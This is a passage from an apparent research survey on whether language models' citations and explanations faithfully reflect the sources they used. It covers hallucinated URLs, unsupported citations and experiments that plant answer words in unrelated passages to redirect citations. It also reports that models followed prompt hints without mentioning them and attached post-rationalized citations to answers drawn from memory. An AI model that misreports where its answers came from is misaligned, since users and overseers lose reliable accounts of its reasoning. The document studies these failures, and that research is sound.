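A fact in a model's memory is harder to remove than a copy in the prompt, but a researcher can compare the model before and after it learns the fact. Trinh and colleagues fine-tuned three models on a collection of cybersecurity texts. When the prompt included no passages, accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose from 42% to 77% for Llama 3 8B and from 54% to 97% for Qwen3 8B. They then built prompts for 1,987 questions, each with three passages from the fine-tuning texts and three from texts not used in fine-tuning.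 They mixed each prompt's six passages and had GPT-4o join them into one document.

They evaluated four attribution methods with four measures:

- *Base-model score*: the accuracy test described earlier, which combines what the top-ranked passages recover alone with what the model loses without them. This uses the model before fine-tuning.
- *Consistency*: how similar the rankings of passages are before and after fine-tuning, with most weight on the top ranks.
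- *Preservation*: the harmonic mean of the base-model score and consistency, which is high only if both are.
- *Source separation*: how often the scores correctly identify which collection a passage came from. Guessing would be right half the time.

The table gives the base-model score for the top-ranked passage, then consistency, then preservation.

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 32B |
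|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.38 / 0.42 / 0.40 | 0.33 / 0.39 / 0.36 | 0.20 / 0.56 / 0.29 |
| TokenShapley | 0.16 / 0.43 / 0.23 | 0.30 / 0.42 / 0.35 | 0.17 / 0.46 / 0.25 |
| AttriBoT | 0.31 / 0.36 / 0.33 | 0.41 / 0.34 / 0.37 | 0.20 / 0.47 / 0.28 |
| TracLLM | 0.61 / 0.36 / 0.45 | 0.62 / 0.34 / 0.44 | 0.46 / 0.37 / 0.41 |

TracLLM may lead on the base-model score because it credits a passage that is enough on its own, even if other passages repeat it. But its rankings were among the least consistent. Two random orderings of six passages would score about 0.33 for consistency, so some of these rankings were barely more alike than chance. Source separation was no better than guessing, and the highest score was 0.52.

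Trinh and colleagues treat low consistency as a failure because they think a passage that contributes to the answer should keep its place when the model learns the same fact. A defender of causal faithfulness would reply that a low score is correct if the fine-tuned model answers just as well without the passage. Cohen-Wang and colleagues designed ContextCite on this principle. If a model answers from what it learned in pretraining rather than the context, the method should not attribute the answer to any passage.

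The disagreement is about what to hold fixed, which Mackie calls the causal field. Radiation may explain why a man developed skin cancer now and not earlier, but not why he developed it when other men with the same exposure did not. If the model's knowledge is part of the fixed background, the passage made no difference. If the knowledge is a condition that could have been absent, the passage and the memory were each sufficient, and NESS counts both as causes. Counting the memory can still change the passage's score. If A, B and the model's memory share the 0.8 equally, A's Shapley value falls from 0.40 to 0.27.

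To explain why a particular model gave a particular answer, it seems right to hold its stored knowledge fixed, because the weights are part of that model. A low score for a passage is then not an error, but it shows only that the model could have given the same answer without the passage. The model may still have taken the answer from the passage rather than from memory.

We would also expect reshuffled rankings from a faithful method here. After fine-tuning, Qwen3 8B could answer almost every question without help, so the differences between passages may have been too small to rank reliably. Fine-tuning may also have changed the model in other ways.

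The source separation result is weaker evidence than it looks. The labels record which collection a passage came from, not whether the model took its answer from the prompt or from memory. The test also used only questions the fine-tuned model could answer without any passages, so there is little reason to expect even a perfectly faithful method to score the unfamiliar passages higher.

Trinh and colleagues are right to warn that users may take a low score to mean that a passage is irrelevant and discard evidence they need to check the answer. To avoid this, a record could show the scores alongside the probability the model gives the answer when it has no passages, and include a separate judgment of whether each passage supports the answer.

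### Facts repeated in training data

A pretraining corpus may contain the same fact thousands of times. Repetition lowered the recall of most gradient methods in the CATT tests.

Removing one source at a time can badly understate the sources' combined effect. Suppose a model that has never seen a fact gets it wrong 90% of the time, and each document stating the fact halves that error rate. After ten documents, the error rate is about 0.09%. Removing one document raises it to 0.18%, so each document appears to account for less than a tenth of a percentage point. These ten effects add up to less than one point, but removing all ten documents would raise the error rate by about 90 points.

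In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019), Koh, Ang and colleagues tested whether adding up the influence scores of single examples predicts the effect of removing a whole group. They trained logistic regression models on five datasets and removed groups containing 0.25% to 25% of the examples. They made many of the groups out of similar examples so that the predictions would be as inaccurate as possible. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was still 0.89 to 0.99, but the predictions were usually too small.

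The reason is the same as in the earlier example of fitting a mean, but the error grows with the size of the group. If a quarter of the data points are copies of one value, removing them all moves the mean a third more than the influence estimate predicts.

The correlations suggest that influence scores may rank groups well even when they get the size of the effects wrong. But Koh and colleagues also show that this does not always hold, and a logistic regression is far simpler than a language model. In a language model, the scores may also miss the group if the method can't detect that its members convey the same fact.

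Scoring groups of examples can also be more useful than scoring single examples. A developer deciding whom to pay or which supplier to drop needs to know the effect of removing everything from that person or supplier. Koh and colleagues grouped a language dataset by the crowdworker who wrote each example and found that workers' influence was unrelated to how many examples they had contributed.

### When to name a group, and when to give no list

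If several sources were each enough to produce the answer, a faithful attribution should identify the whole group and mark each member as sufficient. If the answer needed all of them, it should mark them all as necessary. A tester can check either claim by deleting the whole group from the prompt, then adding its members back one at a time.

Sometimes no group of sources small enough to list made the difference to an answer. Suppose a million training documents each raised an answer's log-odds by the same tiny amount, and together they raised its probability from 0.1 to 0.9. Removing any ten would lower the probability by about four millionths, while removing half would lower it to 0.5. The training data had a large effect, but a list of the top ten documents would be arbitrary even if every attribution score were exact.

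Real influence is less even than this. Grosse and colleagues found a few very high scores. A short list is worth giving if removing all the listed documents together would eliminate much of the total effect. If it would eliminate very little, a description of the kind of text involved, such as code that calculates slopes, is more informative. If the influential documents also have nothing recognisable in common, no list explains the output.

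## How often do cited passages support the statements they are attached to?

Wallat and colleagues' definition of a faithful citation requires the cited passage to support the statement. Readers can check this by comparing the two texts, without accessing the model or running it repeatedly. Researchers have therefore measured support more than any other property of citations.

### How researchers score support

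Most studies split an answer into claims, fetch the page cited for each one, and have a person or a language model judge whether the claim follows from the page. They report citation recall, citation precision or both. Recall is the share of claims that are supported by their citations, counting only claims that need a source. Precision is the share of citations that support the claim they are attached to.

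Suppose an answer makes four claims about a bridge, all of which need a source:

| Claim | Pages cited | Support |
|---|---|---|
| It opened in 1932 | A | A gives the date |
| It is 500 metres long | B and C | B gives the length, C is about another bridge |
| It carries eight lanes | None | None |
| It replaced a ferry | None | None |

Two of the four claims have support, so recall is 50%. Two of the three citations support their claims, so precision is 67%. Removing the citation to C would raise precision to 100%, but half the claims would still have no support.

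Language models now do most of the judging, and they make mistakes. For medical answers, the automatic judge in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024) agreed with the consensus of three doctors 88% of the time. Suppose a judge is wrong about 12% of supported claims and 12% of unsupported ones. A system that supports 90% of its claims will then score about 80%, while one that supports 50% will still score 50%. Such errors lower the scores of good systems and shrink the differences between systems.

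Other errors arise before the judge makes a decision. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) used a program that applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. If the cited page supports only the last sentence, the others count as failures. The judge also compared each claim with one page at a time, so a claim that combines facts from two pages could fail against both.

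### References that don't exist

A citation can fail because the reference doesn't exist, the page is about something else, the page is on topic but doesn't contain the claim, or the page contains only part of the claim.

Software can detect many nonexistent references without a judge. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the web addresses that commercial systems cited. When an address didn't work, they looked for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They classed the address as stale if the archive had a copy and as hallucinated if it didn't.

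Across ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, all now at least a year old, 5% to 18% of the addresses didn't work, and 3% to 13% were hallucinated. Google's deep research agent had the highest hallucination rate, at 13.3%, compared with 3.5% for OpenAI's. For four of OpenAI's simpler search models, every dead link was missing from the archive, which suggests that the models made up these addresses instead of copying them from search results. Rao and colleagues call their hallucination rates lower bounds, but some of the addresses counted as hallucinated may have belonged to real pages that the archive never saved.

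They also tested three somewhat newer models on questions from 32 academic and professional fields. The share of dead links was 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude's share ranged from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in healthcare.

Dead links are fairly easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave the models a tool for checking addresses, the share of links confirmed dead in the models' final answers fell below 1%. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, used the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged. The tool couldn't classify 10% to 20% of addresses, mostly because websites blocked it or required payment. It also doesn't check whether a working page supports the claim.

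### Real pages that don't support the claim

Audits of earlier systems had already found many unsupported claims. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), human raters found that an average of 74.5% of citations from four search engines supported the statements they were attached to. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used a pipeline called SourceCheckup to test seven models on medical questions, and found that about 30% of the statements from GPT-4o with web search lacked support.

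Deep research agents, which run many searches and write long reports, have the same problem. Onweller and colleagues tested 14 models as agents on research questions from two benchmarks. They measured how often links worked, how often the linked page was on topic, and how often it supported the facts in the claim. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Link works | Page on topic | Facts supported |
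|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

For GPT-5.4, at least 46% of citations led to a page on the right topic that didn't support the claim. The judge could only pass or fail a claim, so these pages include some that supported part of it. Claude Opus 4.6 scored well below Opus 4.5, so newer models don't always score higher.

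Onweller and colleagues found that citations supported a smaller share of an agent's claims when it was allowed to search more. When they raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, though more than 90% of links still worked and led to relevant pages. They suggest that the models confuse facts from different pages when they have too many to combine. Longer searches may also lead to longer reports with more specific claims, which are harder to support, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

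### Where the errors enter

Many research systems divide the work among several agents, so an error in the final report may have begun at an earlier step. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced errors through three open-source systems in which searcher agents extract or summarise web pages, researcher agents turn the results into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the report. Citation recall in the final reports was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit.

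For each unsupported sentence, Hirsch and colleagues worked backwards:

1. Compare the sentence with the material that the last agent received.
2. If that material doesn't support the sentence, or the agent mishandled the citations, attribute the error to that agent and stop.
3. Otherwise, find the text on which the sentence relied and repeat the test on the agent that wrote it.

In AI-Q, the researcher agent made mistakes in 71% of its sampled sentences and the orchestrator agent in 31%. Yet the method attributed 85% of the errors in the final reports to the orchestrator. One reason is that much of what the researcher writes never reaches the report. The search order may also matter. The method checks the orchestrator first and stops at the first mistake, so if both agents mishandled the same fact, it attributes the error to the orchestrator.

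In AI-Q, about 70% of the orchestrator's errors concerned citations. The orchestrator left citations out, gave only some of those a sentence needed, or relied on notes that had none. The other 30% were hallucinations, meaning claims that its input didn't support. In TrajectoryKit, which ran on a much smaller model, 95% of the errors were hallucinations. Its orchestrator often invented a precise statistic and cited a page that didn't contain it.

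An automatic judge made these classifications and matched the human labels for 76% of 50 sentences. The percentages are therefore rough, but some differences are too large for judging errors to explain easily. For example, AI-Q's extracts from single pages were wrong 3.8% of the time, compared with 62% for its summaries of several pages.

This suggested giving AI-Q's orchestrator the extracts instead of the researcher's notes. On 50 questions, the change raised precision from 87.6% to 94.1% and recall from 64.5% to 69.7%. Telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information raised recall by about as much. The standard errors for recall are three to four points, so the size of this gain is uncertain.

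### Pointing to the right place in a document

A web citation usually names a whole page, but someone checking a long contract needs the exact paragraph or table. *CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could cite evidence that precisely, using 1,897 questions about 711 PDF documents. The model had to answer each question and give the coordinates of a box around each piece of evidence. It received credit only if the answer was correct and the boxes either covered most of the essential evidence or contained other text that clearly supported the answer.

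| Model | Average answer score (out of 100) | Correct answers with the right evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.1 | 76.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 59.0% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 17.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 72.3 | 22.5% |

Slightly misplaced boxes caused only 1% to 5% of the failures. In 35% to 52% of failures, the model answered correctly but put the box on the wrong page or around the wrong item. Ma and colleagues concluded that the models often can't identify their evidence.

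The coordinates themselves were a large part of the problem. In *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels*, Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026) asked six open models to quote their evidence, and used separate software to find each quotation in the document. The share of correct answers that lacked suitable evidence fell from 82–97% with coordinates to 39–65% with quotations, and the quality of the answers hardly changed. A model that places a box on the wrong page may therefore have been able to quote the right passage.

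Like DocAttriBench, *CiteVQA* leaves out many questions about facts that a document repeats, because Ma and colleagues discarded questions for which no single item was essential.

### Why the rates differ so much

The support rates in these studies range from 7% to 94%, partly because the studies count different things. For example, AI-Q's precision was 23 points higher than its recall on the same 50 questions. The choice of questions also affects the rates. AI-Q's recall was 6 points lower on the 20 questions that Hirsch and colleagues used for tracing errors.

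Whole answers are fully supported less often than single claims. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being supported, an answer with ten claims has about a 60% chance of being fully supported. This helps explain why Wu and colleagues found that 50% to 90% of medical responses weren't fully supported, even though about 70% of one model's individual statements were supported.

A system can produce the most supported citations without having the highest share of citations that are supported. *DeepResearch Bench* (2025) credited Google's deep research agent with 111 effective citations per report, far more than any other system, but the agent's citation accuracy was clearly below that of Perplexity's. Google's agent also had the highest rate of hallucinated web addresses in the tests by Rao and colleagues.

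Results can also depend on which copy of the page is checked. Onweller and colleagues fetched pages again after the agent had finished, so a page that had changed or blocked their software could count against the model. Hirsch and colleagues used the text the agents had retrieved. Comparisons between systems are therefore much more reliable within one study than across studies.

### Citations and readers' trust

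Citations make readers trust an answer more, even when the citations don't support it. In an experiment reported in *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025), 4,927 US adults rated AI-generated search results on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. Adding reference links raised people's trust in the results and their willingness to share them, and the increase was as large with broken or invented links as with valid ones. Links did encourage some checking, since people who saw them clicked more and spent longer on the results than people who saw AI answers without links.

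*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller experiment in which 303 people asked a chatbot their own questions. The answers came with zero, one or five citations, and some participants saw random citations taken from other people's questions. Citations raised trust, but five raised it no more than one did. Random citations raised it less than relevant ones.

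Participants hovered over a citation to see its address for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, or about 10%. When they checked random citations this way, their average trust rating for the answer was 7.55 out of 10, about the same as the 7.73 for answers without citations. Checking seems to remove the trust gained from an irrelevant citation, but participants chose when to check, so those who did may have been more doubtful to begin with. Seeing an address is also a very weak check, because readers can use it to spot a page on the wrong topic but not a relevant page that fails to support the claim.

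General users show a similar pattern when they vote between competing answers. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes on answers from search-based models. In a sample of about 800 conversations, users' preferences were almost as strongly associated with irrelevant citations (a coefficient of 0.273) as with supporting ones (0.285). These are correlations, so the citations may not have caused the preferences.

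Researchers judging answers in their own field seem more demanding. *SciArena* (2025) found that they preferred citations that were relevant and correctly attributed. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 of these comparisons and found that people slightly preferred answers with fewer citations, as long as those answers drew on a wider range of sources. Developers also use votes of this kind to train models. If the voters don't check the citations, training could reward a model for adding them whether or not they support its statements.

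### Support without use

A system with perfect citation precision and recall might still never have used the sources it cites. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, ChatGPT wrote each answer before the researchers searched Google for related pages to present as citations. Even if every page had fully supported its answer, none could have affected what ChatGPT wrote. A model that post-rationalizes its citations can also get a perfect score.

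## Do a model's citations match the sources it relied on?

A model's citations can include a passage that it didn't rely on or omit one that it did. Most experiments look for the first error, which post-rationalization produces. Far fewer look for text that shaped an answer but wasn't cited.

### When the citation gets written

The point at which a system adds citations limits what they can show. In the simplest setup, the model answers without any documents, and a search engine then looks for pages that agree with the answer. In a second setup, the model answers with retrieved passages in its prompt, but a separate search supplies the citations. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the paper that defined citation faithfulness, calls the citations from both setups unfaithful by design.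 In the second setup, the separate search might return a passage that the model used, but only by luck.

Other systems have the model choose citations from the passages in its prompt. Some models write the whole answer and then copy it out with citation markers added, while others put a marker at the end of each sentence as they go. These citations can be faithful, because the passages were in the prompt when the model wrote the statement, but they aren't guaranteed to be. A language model writes one token at a time, so even a marker at the end of a sentence comes after the words it applies to. The model might choose the marker using information in its internal states about where those words came from, or it might just pick a passage that resembles what it has written.

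### Planting an answer in another passage

Wallat and colleagues tested whether a model cites passages because they resemble its answer. They used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from retrieved documents. For each question, the model lists the relevant passages, lists the ones it should cite, writes an answer without citations, and then rewrites it with them. The questions were 1,444 real search queries from the Natural Questions dataset, each with five Wikipedia passages.

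The model's list of passages to cite did not reliably predict its final citations. The model cited every listed passage in 820 answers and only some of them in 522.

The main experiment had three steps:

1. Ask a question and note which words the model attaches a citation to. Asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, it cited two passages for "Carl Weathers".
2. Add those words to the end of a different passage.
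3. Ask again, and check whether the model now cites the altered passage for the same words.

One altered passage described Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address and broke off mid-sentence with "Carl Weathers". The model cited this passage along with the two it had cited before.

| Passage that received the words | Cases | Same words in the new answer | Altered passage cited |
|---|---|---|---|
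| Retrieved for an unrelated question | 1,344 | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| Judged relevant by the model but not cited | 702 | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| Cited for a different statement | 829 | 525 | 290 (55%) |

The percentages cover only the answers in which the model produced the same words again. Wallat and colleagues summarise the result as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness. That figure is the share of altered passages that the model cited, not the share of its ordinary citations that are unfaithful.

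The rate may be so much higher for relevant passages because they already contain most of the evidence for the statement. A passage about the cast of *Rocky* that ends with "Carl Weathers" comes close to supporting the answer. To check this, Wallat and colleagues gave the model only the altered passage. It reproduced the statement in 57 of the 273 cases with relevant passages (21%) and in 18 of the 116 with unrelated ones (16%). Most altered passages were therefore not enough to produce the answer, and the model probably reproduced some of the statements from memory.

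In a comparison run, the prompt contained only the full set of passages that the model had originally cited, and the model reproduced the statement in just 111 of the 273 cases (41%). The model may have worded the answer differently, or passages it never cited may have helped shape the original answer.

### A replication with a control

Khan and Bhuyan (September 2026) repeated the experiment in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model. They told it to end each sentence with exactly one citation, so an altered passage could gain a citation only if another passage lost it. They planted whichever four consecutive words of the sentence had the most letters in total.

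In one case, the model answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the Wikipedia article about Ledger. When Khan and Bhuyan added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still in the prompt.

They also added a control that the original experiment lacked. A model might cite an altered passage for reasons that have nothing to do with the planted words, so they measured how often it cites the same passage without them:

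$$\text{effect of planting} = P(\text{cite} \mid \text{words planted}) - P(\text{cite} \mid \text{words absent})$$

For a retrieved passage that the answer didn't cite, the second term must be zero. Removing the words restores the original prompt, and because the model always chose its most probable token, it gives the original answer again. The same reasoning would apply to the 57% for Command R+ if that experiment also ran without randomness.

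Khan and Bhuyan had to run the control for passages from unrelated questions. When these passages contained no planted words, models cited them in 17 of 7,625 cases (0.2%), so almost all of the measured effect came from the planted words.

The control mattered most for passages that the answer already cited for another sentence. After planting, between 79% and 90% of the new answers cited the altered passage somewhere, but without planting the figure was 100%, because Khan and Bhuyan had selected passages that the answer cited. When they counted only citations attached to the sentence in question, planting raised the rate by 11 to 20 percentage points.

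The table shows the effect for retrieved passages that the original answer didn't cite. The first three datasets use Wikipedia, and RAGTruth uses other web pages.

| Dataset | Qwen2.5-7B | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

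The rate for the same model varies fivefold between datasets, so no single number describes how a model cites. Khan and Bhuyan don't know whether the lower rate on RAGTruth comes from its web text or its longer answers.

Khan and Bhuyan tested three existing search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, all built from the same Qwen model with reinforcement learning. The training rewarded correct final answers but not citing the right passage. Khan and Bhuyan switched off the agents' searches and gave the agents and the original model the same passages. None of the agents cited more faithfully than the original model. R-Search did slightly worse on all four datasets, but only the 3-point difference on RAGTruth was statistically significant.

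The experiment could reliably detect changes of about 7 points or more, so it rules out a large improvement, but it might have missed a one-third reduction in the 14% rate. The agents also worked under unfamiliar conditions. Search-R1 replied "I don't know" to 42% of the Natural Questions queries, compared with 30% for the original model, perhaps because it would normally have searched again. An agent that chooses its own searches might cite differently.

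### Why 57% and 14% are not comparable

These two experiments counted different things, so they don't show that the newer, smaller model cites four times as faithfully.

Command R+ cited three passages per statement on average, and it could add the altered passage to the ones it already cited. Qwen had to drop its original citation to cite the altered passage, which is a much stricter test. Wallat and colleagues also excluded every case where the planted words didn't reappear in the answer, while Khan and Bhuyan kept those cases. If we count all 702 cases for Command R+, the 273 citations come to 39%.

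The experiments also planted different words. Command R+ marks the exact words that each citation covers, and these were often the answer itself, such as "Carl Weathers". The Qwen experiment planted the four longest words, which may not include the answer. Finally, Command R+ chose its citations in a second pass over a finished answer, while Qwen wrote them sentence by sentence. This could affect how much a model depends on matching words, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to tell without running one model both ways.

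### What a redirected citation proves

In the Heath Ledger case, the model's citation plainly followed the planted words. But where an answer comes from and how the model picks a citation are separate matters, so this result doesn't show that the model had never used the article about Ledger, or that its original citation was a post-rationalization.

| Where the answer came from | How the model picks the citation | Citation before planting | Citation after planting |
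|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger article | By where the answer came from | Ledger article | Ledger article |
| Ledger article | By matching words | Ledger article | Possibly the plot summary |
| Memory | By matching words | Ledger article | Possibly the plot summary |

A model that reads the article, answers from it and then cites by matching words would behave like one that answers from memory. The first model's original citation would be faithful under Wallat and colleagues' definition, since the article was in the prompt, supported the answer and caused it. But the model would have found the right source by a method that works only when no other passage contains similar words.

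The experiment shows that the choice of citation depends on wording, so citations chosen this way are unreliable evidence of where an answer came from. It can't show how often the model answered without using the cited passage.

Qwen's redirected citations could also count as following instructions. The prompt told it to answer using only the numbered passages, and after planting, the altered passage did contain the words of the answer. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this possibility but haven't checked by hand how many cases it fits. They also always put the planted words at the end of the passage, which may have made them more noticeable.

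### Changing the text that the model cites

Testing whether an answer depended on the passages requires changing their content. Abbas and colleagues edited dates in the passages and tested models including the Qwen model that Khan and Bhuyan used. Of the 426 Qwen answers they could classify, 391 gave the new value and 35 (8.2%) kept the old one.

So Qwen usually took facts of this kind from the passages, even though a few planted words could redirect its citations. Of the possibilities in the table, reading a passage and then citing by matching words seems more common than answering from memory. This is a rough inference, because the two studies used different questions and prompts. Editing also can't show how often the model relies on memory when its memory and the passage agree.

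Editing passages is also easy to get wrong. At first, Abbas and colleagues changed the text of the passages but not their titles. The text of a passage called "2016 Summer Olympics" might say 2029, and a model that took 2016 from the title would seem to have answered from memory. Correcting this mistake roughly halved the rates they measured.

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on explanations instead of citations. They gave 100 multiple-choice medical questions to ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all now more than a year old. Each model had to explain its answer in up to five steps and quote the words of the question that each step relied on. When the researchers blanked out one quotation at a time and asked again, the answer changed only about 10% of the time.

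This is weaker evidence than it sounds that the models quoted words they hadn't used, because many of the questions probably contained more than enough clues to settle the answer. One question describes a baby with repeated infections, pale skin, silver hair and an unusual feature in his blood cells, all of which point to the same rare syndrome. A doctor would probably make the same diagnosis without being told about the silver hair, but that doesn't mean a doctor who was told about it would ignore it. Blanking out all the quotations at once would be a better test of whether they mattered.

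### How one model decides to cite

Looking inside a model can show what its citations depend on. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) studied what makes Llama 3.1 8B add a citation to a short answer. In a typical prompt, a document says that Kampala is the capital of Uganda and the question asks for Uganda's capital. They ran each question twice, once with the relevant document and once with an irrelevant one.

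They then used activation patching, which copies part of the model's internal state from one run into the other. After "The capital of Uganda is Kampala", the model can open a citation with a bracket or end the sentence with a full stop. The researchers measured how strongly it preferred the bracket, and scored each patch by how much of the difference between the two runs it restored:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{irrelevant}}{\text{relevant} - \text{irrelevant}}$$

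Suppose the preference is 4 with the relevant document and −2 with the irrelevant one. If a patch raises it from −2 to 1, the score is $3/6 = 0.5$.

The question is identical in both runs, but copying the model's internal state at the word "Uganda" in the question from one run to the other was enough to restore the citation or remove it. By that point, the state seems to record that the same name appeared in the document. Attention heads in the middle layers then pass this information on. Disrupting a single head in layer 15 removed more than 60% of the preference for a citation, but no head could restore much of it alone.

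van Dort and Heuss had expected the decision to depend heavily on the model's internal state at the answer itself, "Kampala", since a faithful citation should depend on how the model arrived at the answer. That state was not among the strongest influences. They conclude that the model relies on shallow cues such as matching names, and that citing may run in parallel with answering. This would explain why planted words attract citations.

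The evidence that citing and answering are separate processes is incomplete, because the study didn't trace how the model produced the answer and so couldn't compare the two. The test may also have encouraged name matching, since the irrelevant documents were randomly chosen facts and a matching name was enough to identify the relevant one. A document about Uganda that didn't mention its capital would have been harder to tell from the relevant one. The findings are also limited to how the model decides whether to cite one document, not how it chooses among several. On questions with many documents, the model cited exactly the right ones 0.1% of the time, and strengthening the parts of the model that promote citation raised this to 2.4%.

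### Why these citations are hard to detect

Abbas and colleagues tested whether checking that a source supports an answer misses post-rationalized citations, which a model attaches to an answer it produced from memory. They used software that judges whether one text follows from another, and it did no better than chance at distinguishing answers drawn from memory from those drawn from the passages.

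The claim is right, but this result is weak evidence for it. In the edited prompts, the passages cited for answers from memory didn't agree with those answers. For Qwen2.5-7B, none of the 35 passages contained the value in the answer, compared with 96.5% of those cited for other answers. Searching the passages for that number would have separated the two groups almost perfectly. The software failed because it didn't detect the mismatch. In an ordinary prompt the numbers would match, so no check of whether a passage supports the answer could show that the answer came from memory.

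Abbas and colleagues also tested whether attribution methods could identify answers that came from the model's memory. Removing passages one at a time gave an average AUC of 0.61 across six models, where guessing gives 0.5. ContextCite, tested on one model, scored 0.51. The best results, about 0.79, came from comparing the model's predictions at the token where the disputed value appeared, with the passages and without them.

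Even this signal mostly shows what the model can produce without the passages. Qwen could produce the value without any passages for 220 of the claims, but it relied on memory for 29 of them and followed the edited passage for the other 191. A method that detects only whether the model could produce the value by itself will wrongly flag all 191 as coming from memory.

At most 45% of the flags were correct, so a system that marked suspicious citations would have produced more false alarms than correct warnings. This might be acceptable if missing an error is much worse than a false alarm. If a missed error is three times as bad, flagging is worthwhile whenever more than a quarter of the flags are correct. But Abbas and colleagues found little or no benefit at that ratio for five of the six models.

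### Hints that change the answer without being mentioned

Citations can also omit something that shaped the answer. Researchers have tested this most directly by adding a hint to a prompt. They ask a question with and without the hint. If the answer changes to the one the hint suggests, the hint probably caused the change. They then check whether the model's explanation mentions the hint.

Wallat and colleagues cite Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) as showing that reasoning models change their answers in response to subtle hints without reflecting this in their written reasoning. They suggest that planted words may similarly point the model towards an answer.

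Afolabi and colleagues used much more obvious hints in their medical study, such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B." With correct hints, all three models answered at least 99% of the questions correctly. The table shows the results for incorrect hints.

| Model | Chose the hinted option | Fall in accuracy | Mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | 65 points | Almost never |
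| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80% | 69 points | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 74 points | Almost never |

The models usually answered these questions correctly without help, so chance can't explain why they chose the wrong option so often. For ChatGPT and Gemini, a one-sentence hint in the prompt determined most of the answers, but their explanations hardly ever mentioned it. Claude mentioned the hint about half the time but followed it about as often as the others.

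The researchers searched for mentions with a fixed set of patterns, so they may have missed some subtle ones. The models may also have treated the hint as an instruction from the user, who wouldn't need to be told about it. That explanation wouldn't apply if the hint came from a web page the user had never seen. But Afolabi and colleagues didn't test hints in retrieved pages or ask the models to cite sources, so the results only suggest what a list of citations might leave out.

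### Pages that a search system reads but doesn't credit

When a system searches the web, researchers can compare the pages it opens with the pages it cites. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (2025) defines an attribution gap as the number of relevant websites visited minus the number of different websites cited. The gap was zero for 39% of responses. About 30% of responses had no citations, but only 15.6% involved no website visits. So in at least 14% of responses, the system visited at least one website but cited none.

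Comparing the number of sites a system visits with the number it cites can identify responses worth checking, but it can't show which sites influenced the answer. A system may open a page that contains nothing useful and rightly leave it out. The counts can also match when the credit is inaccurate, as when a system visits three sites and cites three others. A tester would have to remove the uncited pages to find out whether they affected the answer.

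The reasons for missing citations also differed between systems. Gemini gave no citations in 92% of its responses, but it usually answered without visiting any site, even with its search tool switched on. Many of those answers must have come from memory, so there was no page to credit. GPT-4o appeared to cite nearly everything relevant that it visited. However, some of the links in its answers were missing from its log of visits, and the paper suggests that the log may list only the pages that the model cited. If so, auditors can't use the log to find uncredited pages. Newer systems have since replaced both, but the problem remains for any outside auditor who depends on a log that the provider has filtered.

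### Whether search agents' reasoning reflects what they retrieved

Many search agents write out their reasoning between searches, which might give a fuller account of their sources than citations do. In *Beyond Correctness*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested whether each search followed from the reasoning before it, whether the reasoning after a search used the results, and whether the final answer followed from the last piece of reasoning.

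On Natural Questions, Search-R1's searches followed from its stated reasons 94% of the time, ReSearch's 87% and DeSA's 63%. The table gives the agents' results on the same dataset for the other two tests. A language model judged whether the reasoning used the search results, and a simple text search checked whether the reasoning contained the final answer.

| Agent | Correct answers | Reasoning used the results | Reasoning contained the answer |
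|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 48.0% | 69% | 81% |
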